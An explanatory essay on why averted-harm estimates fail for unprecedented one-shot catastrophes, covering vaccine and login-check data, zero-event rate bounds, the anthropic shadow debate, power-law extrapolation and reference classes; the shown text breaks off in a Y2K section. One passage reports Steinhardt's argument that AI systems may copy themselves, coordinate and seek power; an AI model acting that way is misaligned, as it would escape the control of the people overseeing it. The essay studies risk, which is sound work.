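# Why averted-burden evaluation breaks down for unprecedented one-shot catastrophes

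## How averted harm is calculated, and what a one-shot catastrophe takes away

Averted burden is the harm people would have suffered without a preventive measure, minus the harm they suffer with it. Health agencies, safety regulators and security teams use it to judge vaccines, seat belts and login checks, because prevented harm can't be counted directly. When a person is vaccinated, for example, nobody can observe how that person would have fared without the vaccine. This unobserved alternative is called the counterfactual, and much of the work of evaluating prevention is estimating it.

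Estimates of averted harm are good when the harm is frequent and affects some people but not others, because data from those cases show how much prevention reduced the risk. Disasters that have never occurred, such as human extinction or a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, don't provide that data. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the possible losses are so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability could plausibly have very high expected value. But calculating that value still requires an estimate of the size of the reduction.

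### The calculation, with a vaccine

The usual formula multiplies four things:

$$B = N \times (r_0 - r_1) \times h \times s$$

Here $B$ is the averted burden and $N$ is the number of people (or accounts, or reactors) exposed to the hazard. The rate $r_0$ is how often the harmful event occurs over a stated period without the intervention, $r_1$ is how often it occurs with the intervention, and $h$ is the harm per event. The factor $s$ is the share of the credit that belongs to the research behind the intervention, and an evaluator judging only the intervention leaves it out. Efficacy, the figure newspapers usually report, is the relative drop in the rate, $1 - r_1/r_0$. It includes neither $N$ nor $h$, and a measure with very high efficacy against a rare, mild event may avert almost no harm.

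Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial is an ideal case for the formula. The company randomly assigned about 30,400 volunteers to receive the vaccine or a placebo, with about 15,210 in each group. By 21 November 2020, Medical Xpress (2020) reported, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill and 11 in the vaccine group. These counts give an $r_0$ of 1.22% and an $r_1$ of 0.07%, for an efficacy of 94.1%. Among every 100,000 people vaccinated, we would expect about 72 cases instead of 1,216, so the vaccine averts about 1,144 cases over the few months of the trial.

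*Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine at Completion of Blinded Phase*, by El Sahly, Baden and colleagues, followed the same trial up to March 2021 and reported 744 cases with placebo and 55 with the vaccine. Efficacy had hardly changed since the earlier count, at 93.2%, but cases averted per 100,000 had roughly quadrupled, to about 4,530. This was because the volunteers had spent longer at risk and the epidemic had worsened. The rate of illness in the placebo group had risen from 56.5 to 136.6 cases per 1,000 person-years. Even a precise efficacy figure is therefore not enough to estimate the number of cases averted without also knowing $r_0$.

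The harm per event can also differ with and without the intervention. El Sahly and colleagues counted 106 severe cases in the placebo group and 2 in the vaccine group, so about 14% of the illnesses were severe without the vaccine and about 4% with it. The stricter formula, $N \times (r_0 h_0 - r_1 h_1)$, gives each situation its own harm and yields 684 severe cases averted per 100,000, compared with about 646 from the simple version, which uses a single $h$. The gap is small here, but the simple version would miss the entire benefit of a seat belt, which makes crashes less harmful without preventing them.

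No trial measures the remaining term, $s$. Moderna developed the vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health and, according to Medical Xpress, received $2.5 billion of federal money. If an evaluator gives one laboratory half the credit, its share is 572 of the 1,144 averted cases, but if the evaluator gives it a tenth, its share falls to 114. "Share" can also mean what the world would have lost without one research effort. That can be a much smaller number than dividing the credit among everyone who contributed, because many of the same people could have been protected by another vaccine had Moderna never started. The review *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* lists the rival vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech at 95% efficacy. Both readings of $s$ are defensible, and the trial data give no reason to prefer either.

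### The same calculation with worse data

Data breaches recur daily, and security researchers have borrowed the arithmetic used for vaccines to measure how well defenses prevent them. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts at Microsoft over five months of 2022. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to the password. They estimated that intruders got into 1.0071% of accounts without it and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%, or about 999 break-ins averted per 100,000 accounts.

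The number looks as reliable as Moderna's but is much less so. Administrators chose whether to require the second check, so it was not randomly assigned, and those who required it may well have been more careful in other ways. Microsoft also sells the product. $r_0$ also had to be estimated, because many people who notice an intruder change their password and tell no one, so reported cases fall short of the true number. Meyer and colleagues used a method that epidemiologists apply to under-reported behaviour such as drug use. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious activity and confirmed 15,195 compromised accounts among those without the second check. From a separate random sample, the team estimated that this review had caught about 0.2% of all such compromises, and scaled the count up to 7.1 million, some 466 times the confirmed number. A 20% error in the estimated fraction would leave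 the efficacy at about 99% but change the count of averted break-ins by roughly 20%.

Under-reporting affects the whole field of cyber risk. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 43% of businesses said they had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. Only 40% of those had reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation. DSIT warns that the survey may underestimate the problem, because it can include only what organisations noticed and were willing to disclose. Woods and Böhme, who review attempts to quantify cyber risk in *SoK*, describe even the claim that breaches are becoming more frequent as contested.

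Attackers also adapt to defences, so an old efficacy figure is a poor guide to the present. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that criminals have turned to fake text messages and phone calls as people have grown wary of email, and succeed 40% more often that way. Software flaws have also overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual report. A second login check is very effective against stolen passwords but does not fix software flaws. The 99.22% figure from 2022 may still be right for the attacks it covered, but we can infer little from it about the total harm averted in 2026.

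For government programmes, it can be impossible to estimate what would have happened without them. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, discusses the American campaign to disrupt ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment. After the government stepped up its operations, Microsoft's figures appeared to show attacks nearly tripling in late 2024. Attacks might have quadrupled without the extra operations, or the gangs might have bought new tools and moved on to less defended victims, with no net effect. Scott thinks the available data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, even though ransomware attacks happen all the time.

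Money and patience can reduce these defects, and a security team that wants a proper control group can usually have one. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* overview, organisations with a set of basic security controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. That comparison is open to the same doubt, since organisations that choose to adopt the controls may already be more careful. Ho, Mirian and colleagues removed that doubt in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* by running a randomised experiment. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns (emails that try to trick the reader into giving something away) to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. They concluded that the phishing training commonly used by firms offers limited value.

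### Three inputs, and three ways of losing them

The calculation draws on three kinds of information. A base rate is how often the event has happened in the past, per person, system or year, and is the usual source for $r_0$. A comparison group is a set of similar people, firms or countries that did not get the intervention, used to estimate what would have happened without it. Feedback is observed outcomes that show whether an estimate or a measure was right, in time to correct it.

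Feedback is easy to undervalue because the mistakes it corrects disappear. The German company CureVac, like Moderna, built a COVID-19 vaccine on messenger RNA, and *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* gives its efficacy in late-stage testing as 48.2%. Without trial results, the two candidates could easily have seemed equally effective. Scott gives a similar example involving passwords. The US standards agency NIST used to recommend complex characters and frequent resets, reasonably expecting both to make passwords harder to guess. Users responded by recycling near-identical passwords with "123!" on the end, attackers compiled lists of the common tricks, and the advice made accounts less secure. NIST could change its guidance because attackers kept breaking into accounts and people could examine how they did it.

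Extinction and similar disasters pose at least three problems for calculating averted harm, and each removes a different input. Discussions of these disasters tend to treat the problems as one.

An unprecedented event has no base rate because it has never happened. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, distinguish probabilities based on observed frequencies from probabilities that express a degree of belief. Only the second kind is directly available for an unprecedented event, unless an analyst builds a model from other events that have occurred. Novelty alone is a modest handicap, though, because a comparison group can make up for the missing history. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, note that events with some unprecedented property happen all the time, and COVID-19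 was one. When Moderna began work in January 2020, there was no yearly rate of the disease, but by November the placebo group had provided one.

When a hazard reaches everyone at once and the safeguard is also worldwide, there is no comparison group like a trial's placebo arm, because nobody faces the hazard without protection. Familiar hazards can also pose this problem. A severe solar storm, for example, can disturb power grids across much of the planet at the same time. But such storms recur, and Beard and colleagues cite estimates of their frequency from past records, so an evaluator could at least compare one storm with the next.

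Shared exposure also changes what an observer can learn about a probability from the outcome. Suppose that 15,210 people each run an independent 1.22% risk of illness. About 185 will fall ill, and a repeat would usually produce a count within 30 of that. Now suppose that all 15,210 share a single 1.22% risk, so that either everyone falls ill or no one does. The expected number of cases is still 185, but an observer would see no cases 98.8% of the time and 15,210 cases otherwise. The formula gives the same $B$ for both situations, but an observer can estimate the rate from the outcome only in the first.

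The remaining feature of a one-shot catastrophe, by definition, is that there is no recovery afterwards and so no second attempt at prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that a catastrophe causes extinction only if it kills everybody or prevents the survivors from recovering in the long term. The absence of recovery also removes feedback. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once".

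Feedback fails when irreversible harm also falls on whoever would have made the correction. A COVID-19 death is irreversible, but the doctors can treat the next patient differently. Feedback can also fail without everyone dying. Greaves argues that a definition of existential catastrophe should include cases such as a totalitarian regime gaining permanent control of the world. People living under it could know that prevention had failed but have no way to act on that knowledge.

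The table sets five hazards against the three inputs. The entries are rough, and a specialist in any one row could argue with them.

| Hazard | Base rate | Comparison group | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Yes, from case counts | Yes, including randomised trials | Yes, often within months |
| Data breaches | Yes, but many go unreported | Yes, though firms often select themselves | Yes, though attackers adapt |
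| Reactor meltdown | Thin: very few events | Partial: other plants and countries | Yes, but slow and costly |
| Y2K computer bug | None before the date | Partial: some countries and firms prepared less | Partial: people could repair faults, but the date came once |
| Human extinction | None for humans | None | None |

The Y2K bug, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000, is hard to classify. It resembled extinction in that it was unprecedented and reached the whole world on the same night. But a failed payroll system could be repaired in January, and some places had prepared more than others, so there was still some basis for comparison. Reactor meltdowns, by contrast, have a short record of real accidents, and engineers can redesign the next plant after one. Dividing hazards only into "ordinary" and "existential" would group Y2K with meltdowns and hide that an evaluator lacks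 different things in each case.

The risks in the extinction row differ in how well they can be estimated. The review *Extinction of the human species* finds more robust data for threats that do not come from human activity, and far greater uncertainty for those that people create. Researchers have used the record of past asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list advanced AI among the possible sources of what they call unseen risk, in which a new kind of activity causes harm that the people behind it did not foresee. A programme to deflect asteroids can start from an estimate of $r_0$, even if it never gets a comparison group or a second try, whereas a programme against an unprecedented technology has to find a substitute for $r_0$ as well.

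## Estimating a rate when the event has never happened

The simplest substitute for $r_0$ is a count of the years in which the event could have happened and didn't. A long record without the event rules out high rates, since a frequent event would probably have happened by now. Statisticians have two standard ways of getting a number from such a record.

### What a run of zeros can tell us

Suppose an event has the same probability $p$ of occurring in each year, independently of the other years. The chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. To find the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well, we can set this chance at 5% and solve for $p$:

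$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = -2.996 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The result is called the rule of three. After $n$ trials without an event, $3/n$ is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate. Drug regulators require it when a suspected side effect has not shown up in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For example, if none of the 15,210 people in the vaccine group of Moderna's trial had developed a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 5,070.

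The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted a best guess instead of an upper limit. His rule starts from the assumption that, before any data come in, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. It then weights each value by how well it predicts the record and takes the average:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

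We can apply both rules to nuclear war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so at least two states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, without a nuclear exchange. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 3.9% a year (3.8% if we solve the equation exactly), and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/79, or 1.3%.

The ceiling is easy to misread as an estimate. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, there would be a 93% chance of going 77 years without an exchange, and if it were 1 in a million, the chance would be over 99.9%. The record fits both about equally well, though one is a thousand times the other. Lowering the ceiling to 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without an exchange.

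Much of Laplace's figure comes from its starting assumption, though it looks more like an estimate than the rule of three's upper bound does. The assumption is that all values of $p$ are equally plausible, so someone who held it in 1949 would have thought the yearly chance of nuclear war as likely to be above 50% as below it. Another common assumption, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, lowers the answer to 0.6%. With no data, Laplace's rule gives one-half and the rule of three rules out no value of $p$, so neither is useful for a technology in its first year.

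Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance of nuclear war over a century is 100/178, or 56%. Compounding 1.3% a year gives 72%, which is too high because it ignores that each further year without war would lower the estimate.

A count of zero is also only as reliable as the search for events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a side effect, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Nobody would overlook a nuclear war, but a laboratory could release a pathogen without anyone noticing, so a record of no releases may partly reflect a failure to detect them.

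In an averted-burden estimate, a ceiling on $r_0$ limits how much risk an intervention can remove. If the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange is at most 3.8%, no treaty can lower it by more than 3.8 percentage points. But there is no matching floor, so the same treaty might avert almost nothing. We also can't tell from 77 years without an exchange whether we avoided one through deterrence, diplomacy or luck.

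### Two hundred thousand years of survival

A much longer run of zeros is available for extinction from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They assume a constant extinction rate $\mu$, which makes the probability of surviving $t$ years $e^{-\mu t}$, the continuous version of $(1-p)^n$. In place of the usual 5%, their two main bounds use cut-offs of one in a million and one in ten:

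$$e^{-\mu t} = 10^{-6} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu = \frac{13.8}{200{,}000} = 6.9 \times 10^{-5}$$

$$e^{-\mu t} = 10^{-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu = \frac{2.30}{200{,}000} = 1.15 \times 10^{-5}$$

The first bound is roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. If the natural extinction rate were that high, our species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat higher rates as all but impossible. The second bound is 1 in 87,000 a year, and they are less confident in it. The rule of three gives a bound between these, 1 in 67,000. Over a century, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' two bounds correspond to extinction risks of about 0.7% and 0.1%.

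Starting the count earlier lowers both bounds. Counting from the date of a Moroccan fossil, 315,000 years ago, lowers them to about 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers them to 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 870,000, though this requires treating our ancestors' survival as our own.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked the bounds against evidence from outside our species. Among the estimates they collected for mammals, the highest typical rate was 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, far below either bound. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions occur once every 17,000 years by one estimate, a higher rate than the 1-in-87,000 bound, but most of them probably don't threaten extinction. Human communities in South Africa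 thrived through the most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

The calculation assumes a hazard that has stayed constant or declined, so it doesn't cover dangers that our ancestors never faced. For nuclear war, the relevant record is 77 years, not 200,000. Putting $t = 77$ into the same formula raises the two bounds to about 16% and 3% a year. If a new hazard with a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone had begun in 1949, we would have had a 46% chance of surviving until now, and the preceding 199,900 years would provide no evidence about it.

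Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to illustrate how far a modern risk might exceed the natural bound. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower figure would mean a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction in 1962, more than four times the 1-in-14,000 bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is illustrative and Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement, so the example shows only that a low natural bound is no reason to think the risk from nuclear war is low.

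The bound is still somewhat useful for natural hazards that modern life has made worse. Anyone who claims that a naturally emerging disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how travel, crowding or other modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14.

Occasionally, natural events can also help us estimate the risk from a new technology. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered the fear that a particle accelerator might set off a process that destroys the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and physicists had argued that these were at least 1,000 times more likely to start such a disaster than an accelerator was. Tegmark and Bostrom put the natural rate at no more than about one per billion years, which limits the accelerator risk to about one in a trillion a year. This method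 works because similar collisions have happened naturally many times, so it can't be used for nuclear arsenals or advanced AI, which have no comparable natural record.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Tegmark and Bostrom based that natural bound on the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed much earlier. They did not base it on the Earth's long survival because, they argued, observers can exist only where no catastrophe has wiped them out, so we would find that the Earth had survived however dangerous the universe was. Our survival would not even rule out a typical region of space being sterilised every 10,000 years.

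Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, put the worry into a small model. Let $P$ be the probability that a catastrophe strikes over some period and $Q$ the probability that humans survive one. For people who are alive afterwards, the probability that there is a catastrophe in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

Ćirković's example sets the probability of a catastrophe, $P$, at 0.5 and the probability that people survive it, $Q$, at 0.1. Of 1,000 planets under those conditions, about 500 escape the catastrophe, and about 50 of the 500 it strikes still have people afterwards. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, have a catastrophe in their history, although the true chance was 1 in 2. Ćirković concluded that survivors would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5, and that the factor becomes infinite for a catastrophe nobody can survive.

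*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and its title is now the usual name for the supposed effect. If the paper is right, a past without extinction is very weak evidence about the chance of extinction, and does not support the bounds of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out half of the evidence. His model has a supervolcano that may erupt before each generation with chance $P$, and life survives each eruption with chance $Q$. Jack, who belongs to the $n$th generation, knows $Q$ and wants to estimate $P$. He finds traces of $k$ eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of exactly that history is

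$$(PQ)^k(1-P)^{n-k} = Q^k \times P^k(1-P)^{n-k}$$

The factor $Q^k$ does not contain $P$, so it doesn't affect how well one value of $P$ fits the data compared with another. The rest of the formula is the same as for a coin that has landed heads $k$ times in $n$ tosses. Jack should therefore estimate $P$ by the observed frequency $k/n$, as he would estimate the bias of a coin, however deadly the eruptions are.

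We can test this with Ćirković's numbers. Suppose Jack lives in the 11th generation, finds one eruption in the record, and is deciding whether the true chance is 1 in 11 (the observed frequency) or 1 in 2. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

| Observation | Probability if $P$ = 1/11 | Probability if $P$ = 1/2 | Likelihood ratio |
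|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39.1% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for the lower chance |
| One eruption on record, given that life survived | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher chance |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | 72 to 1 for the lower chance |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with a single eruption is evidence for the higher chance, but survival is much stronger evidence for the lower one. Multiplying the two ratios gives 72 to 1 in favour of the lower chance, the same as for a coin that came up heads once in 11 tosses. Ćirković correctly calculates what survivors will typically find if $P$ is 1/2, but Jack needs to know what $P$ probably is, given what he has found.

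A defender of the shadow can object to the first row that Jack could never have observed his own non-existence, so perhaps he should not count his survival as evidence. Thomas answers by adding Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can obviously treat the Earth's survival as evidence of a low eruption rate. She and Jack can share every fact about the history of both planets, and differ only in that one is Jack and the other is Jill. It is hard to see how either could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

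*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay with the same core argument, uses a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. Someone who thinks survival is uninformative should be indifferent between keeping the gun for a second round and switching. Yet players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1% for players who switch. One reader objected that a likelihood should cover only the histories an observer could have seen, but later withdrew the objection. The essay finds that an anthropic shadow can still arise if there are a great many inhabited planets and an observer reasons as a random member of only those civilisations that have reached the same stage as ours. It rejects this reasoning as too arbitrary, because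 nobody can define "the same stage" outside a toy model.

Thomas's reply also rests on a premise he acknowledges is controversial, that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. One could instead apply that principle at an imaginary earlier point, when a person knows that they exist but not who they are, and the two versions sometimes disagree. The algebra is correct, so a critic has to challenge the premise. But the alternative makes ordinary reasoning about coins depend on how many people a coin toss might bring into existence. That seems a serious drawback, and Thomas has the stronger argument.

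For natural extinction, the choice may not matter much. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recalculated their bounds to address the objection, assuming that humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If that stage arrives by chance at a constant rate, the bounds loosen at most from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 and from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. High extinction rates remain implausible because the few species that survived them would mostly have developed science early, and so would find that their past was short. The bounds collapse only if science takes a nearly fixed length of time to develop, with almost no chance of arriving sooner. Thomas argues that even then, the long wait is evidence that extinction is rare.

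Settling the dispute also doesn't help much with recent hazards. In Thomas's model, Jack can be confident that the observed frequency is close to the true rate only when $n$ is large. With 77 years of nuclear weapons, or a few years of a newer technology, the record is too short to give a tight bound on the rate, whether or not the shadow exists.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

Many catastrophes that have never happened have smaller relatives that have. There has been no pandemic that killed everyone, but there have been many that killed thousands or millions. If the frequency of events falls with their size in a regular way, an analyst can fit a curve to the small ones and extend it. The usual choice is a power law:

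$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-a}$$

Here $X$ is the size of an event, $x_0$ is the smallest size included in the data, and the exponent $a$ determines how quickly large events become rare. With $a = 1$, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare. Multiplying the probability by the number of events per year above $x_0$ gives a yearly rate.

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected historical wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters. He found 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such a disaster each year. Above that size, the frequencies roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 1, so disasters that kill at least 10% should have about a 0.2% chance of occurring each year, or a 5% chance over the next 25 years.

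Extending the line by another factor of ten, to the death of everyone, would give 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. Steinhardt doesn't extend it that far, for good reason. The worst event in his data is the Black Death, which killed 27% of humanity, and a rate of 1 in 5,000 is nearly three times the highest natural extinction rate consistent with humanity's 200,000 years of survival. Either the true rate falls below the line before the death toll reaches 100%, or wars and epidemics since 1500 have posed a greater extinction risk than our distant ancestors faced. The line also overestimates the rate of events that kill 0.1% of humanity, predicting 20% a year where Steinhardt found 8%.

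Small errors in the exponent become large errors in the answer. Suppose we have data on attacks that kill at least 80,000 people and want the chance that such an attack kills 8 billion, five orders of magnitude more:

$$(10^5)^{-0.5} = 10^{-2.5} \approx \frac{1}{316} \qquad\qquad (10^5)^{-0.7} = 10^{-3.5} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}160}$$

The two exponents look similar, but their answers differ by a factor of ten. With an exponent of 1, the answer would be 1 in 100,000. Historical data rarely determine the exponent this precisely. Its standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events, so Steinhardt's full list of 17 events, going back to 230 BC, would leave an exponent of 1 uncertain by about plus or minus 0.5. Over two orders of magnitude, that range runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. Medieval death tolls are also partly guesswork, which adds more uncertainty.

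The shape of the curve matters even more. Beard and colleagues note that researchers have used power laws for deaths from biological attacks, but that one study of influenza pandemics assumed an exponential distribution, whose tail falls much faster. Suppose that under either curve, 1 event in 10 exceeds ten times the minimum size. The share exceeding 100 times the minimum is then 1 in 100 under a power law and 1 in 100 billion under an exponential distribution. Data on small events may not be enough to tell which curve is right. Beard and colleagues quote one researcher who compared two estimates for extreme solar storms and could place the probability only "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

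Extrapolation is most trustworthy when one mechanism produces events of all sizes, as it does with asteroid impacts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 km across and one every 6 million years for those at least 5 km across. But a regular curve for asteroid size does not give a regular curve for deaths, because the way people die changes with size. A 1 km asteroid kills through blast and fire and may not cause a global catastrophe, whereas a much larger one can throw up enough dust to disrupt photosynthesis everywhere and cause worldwide hunger.

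For threats caused by people, the mechanism often changes with scale as well. A small biological attack might involve a stolen pathogen and a few careless people, while a global one might need a pathogen designed to spread. We can learn little from data on the first kind about how often anyone will attempt the second.

This also matters when judging prevention, because a programme can change the shape of the curve by stopping small events without making large ones rarer. Consider a hazard with an exponent of 1 that produces 100 events a year, of which 10 exceed ten times the minimum size and one exceeds 100 times. A programme that stops the 90 smallest events cuts the total by 90%. An evaluator who assumes that the whole curve has shifted down will predict one event over 100 times the minimum size every ten years, but there will still be one every year. The second login check in the Microsoft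 study could likewise reduce the total without preventing the largest break-ins, if those come through software flaws.

When the exponent is below 1, most of the expected harm is in that tail. With an exponent of 0.5 and damage capped at 100,000 times the minimum, events less than 100 times the minimum size make up 90% of all events but only 1.4% of the expected harm. A programme could prevent all of these smaller events and report an excellent success rate while leaving nearly all of the expected harm in place.

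### Choosing which past events count

Every method so far requires the analyst to decide which past cases belong in the data. The set of cases treated as similar enough to supply a base rate is called a reference class, and there are usually several reasonable ones.

Even the nuclear calculation involved such a choice. It counted from 1949, leaving out Hiroshima and Nagasaki because only one state had the bomb in 1945. If we count from 1945 and include that year as one in which a state used nuclear weapons in war, Laplace's rule, which becomes $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ events, gives 2.4% a year instead of 1.3%. The better start date depends on whether we are worried about an exchange between two nuclear powers (1949) or any use of the weapons (1945).

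The choice of reference class matters far more when the technology is unprecedented. Steinhardt considers two broad classes, disasters that killed many people and extinctions of other species, and his data include other classes that someone might apply to advanced AI.

| Reference class | What happened | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade | 11 in about 500 years | About 2% a year |
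| Extinctions in the fossil record | About one per species per million years | 1 in a million a year |
| Mammals over 1,000 kg, 50,000 to 10,000 years ago, as humans spread | 26 of 33 species died out | 79% over the period |
| Earlier technologies | None killed 1% of humanity, by Steinhardt's account | Zero so far; the ceiling depends on how many we count |

The arithmetic in the last row settles little, because the result depends on what someone counts as a separate technology. With 50 major technologies on the list, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 6% for the next one. With 5,000 inventions, the ceiling falls to 0.06%, even though the facts about AI are the same.

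The figure for large mammals is no easier to interpret. According to the review Steinhardt relies on, humans were the main cause of many of those extinctions, with a changing climate contributing. Someone who sees advanced AI as the arrival of a more capable competitor may find 79% the most relevant number in the table. But losses also varied greatly by region, from 5% of large mammal species in southern Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, to 67% in Australasia, where they had not. The base rate doesn't help an analyst decide which region's situation ours resembles.

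Being new and technological has not been enough to cause a catastrophe, so Steinhardt looks for features that a technology shares with the things that have caused one. Past catastrophes came from natural events that were large from the start, from organisms that copied themselves and spread, and from groups of people who coordinated to gain land, resources or power. He argues that AI has features of the last two, because it can copy itself and systems may coordinate and seek power. This comparison is a better guide than the category "technology", and it gives critics something specific to dispute, such as whether copying software is like the spread of a disease. It does not produce a rate, because we don't know how much each shared feature raises the risk and have no past AI catastrophes from which to measure it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue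 that no suitable reference class for such a catastrophe exists.

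## Finding out what would have happened without the intervention

Even a trustworthy base rate would be only part of what an evaluator needs, because it reflects whatever precautions people were already taking. To judge one precaution, the evaluator also needs the rate in a world without that precaution but otherwise the same.

### Why a comparison needs more than one case

Let $Y_i(0)$ be the harm that a person, firm or country $i$ suffers without an intervention, and $Y_i(1)$ the harm it suffers with one. The averted harm is $Y_i(0) - Y_i(1)$. Evaluators can observe only one of the two terms for any $i$, so they estimate the other from other cases. If they compare the average harm in a group without the intervention and a group with it, the gap has two parts:

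$$\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid \text{without}] - E[Y(1)\mid \text{with}]}_{\text{observed gap}} = \underbrace{E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid \text{with}]}_{\text{averted harm}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid \text{without}] - E[Y(0)\mid \text{with}]}_{\text{selection}}$$

Here $E$ is the average over the group named after the bar. The selection term is the gap that would have existed without the intervention, because the groups already differed. In the Microsoft study of login checks, the gap was 0.9992 percentage points, and intruders got into 0.0079% of the accounts with the second check. Suppose the accounts with the check belonged to more careful organisations, and intruders would have got into only 0.5% of them without it. The check then averted 0.4921 points, and selection accounts for the other 0.5071. Efficacy would still be 98.4%, so someone who looked only at efficacy would hardly notice that the averted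 harm was about half the measured gap.

A randomised trial removes the selection term, on average, by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. With 15,000 people in each group, frail and careless people are split almost evenly between the groups, but random assignment can't provide this balance when each group has only one person.

When evaluators can't randomise, they look for untreated cases that resemble the treated ones. Matching pairs each treated firm with an untreated firm of, for example, the same size and industry. This accounts for recorded differences, but not for those that are rarely recorded, such as how careful a manager is. When only one country or region adopts a measure, synthetic control builds a comparison from several others. Suppose that a mixture of 60% of one neighbour's road deaths and 40% of another's has tracked a country's own road deaths for 20 years. If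 the country then lowers its speed limit and its neighbours don't, the same mixture estimates the deaths it would have had under the old limit.

All these methods estimate what would have happened from people who went without the intervention, so none of them works for a safeguard that covers the whole planet. An evaluator can still compare the planet with its own past, but if the event has never happened, the comparison gives the same result whether or not the safeguard worked. No two states had exchanged nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and none have since. The before-and-after difference is therefore zero, whether the treaty prevented three wars or none.

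### The Y2K bug

If countries respond differently to a new worldwide threat, as they did to the Y2K bug, evaluators may still be able to compare their outcomes. Early programmers had written years with two digits to save storage, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. People worried first about payroll and accounting software, then about the chips embedded in lifts, pipelines and power stations. Some expected that failures would spread from one system to the next.

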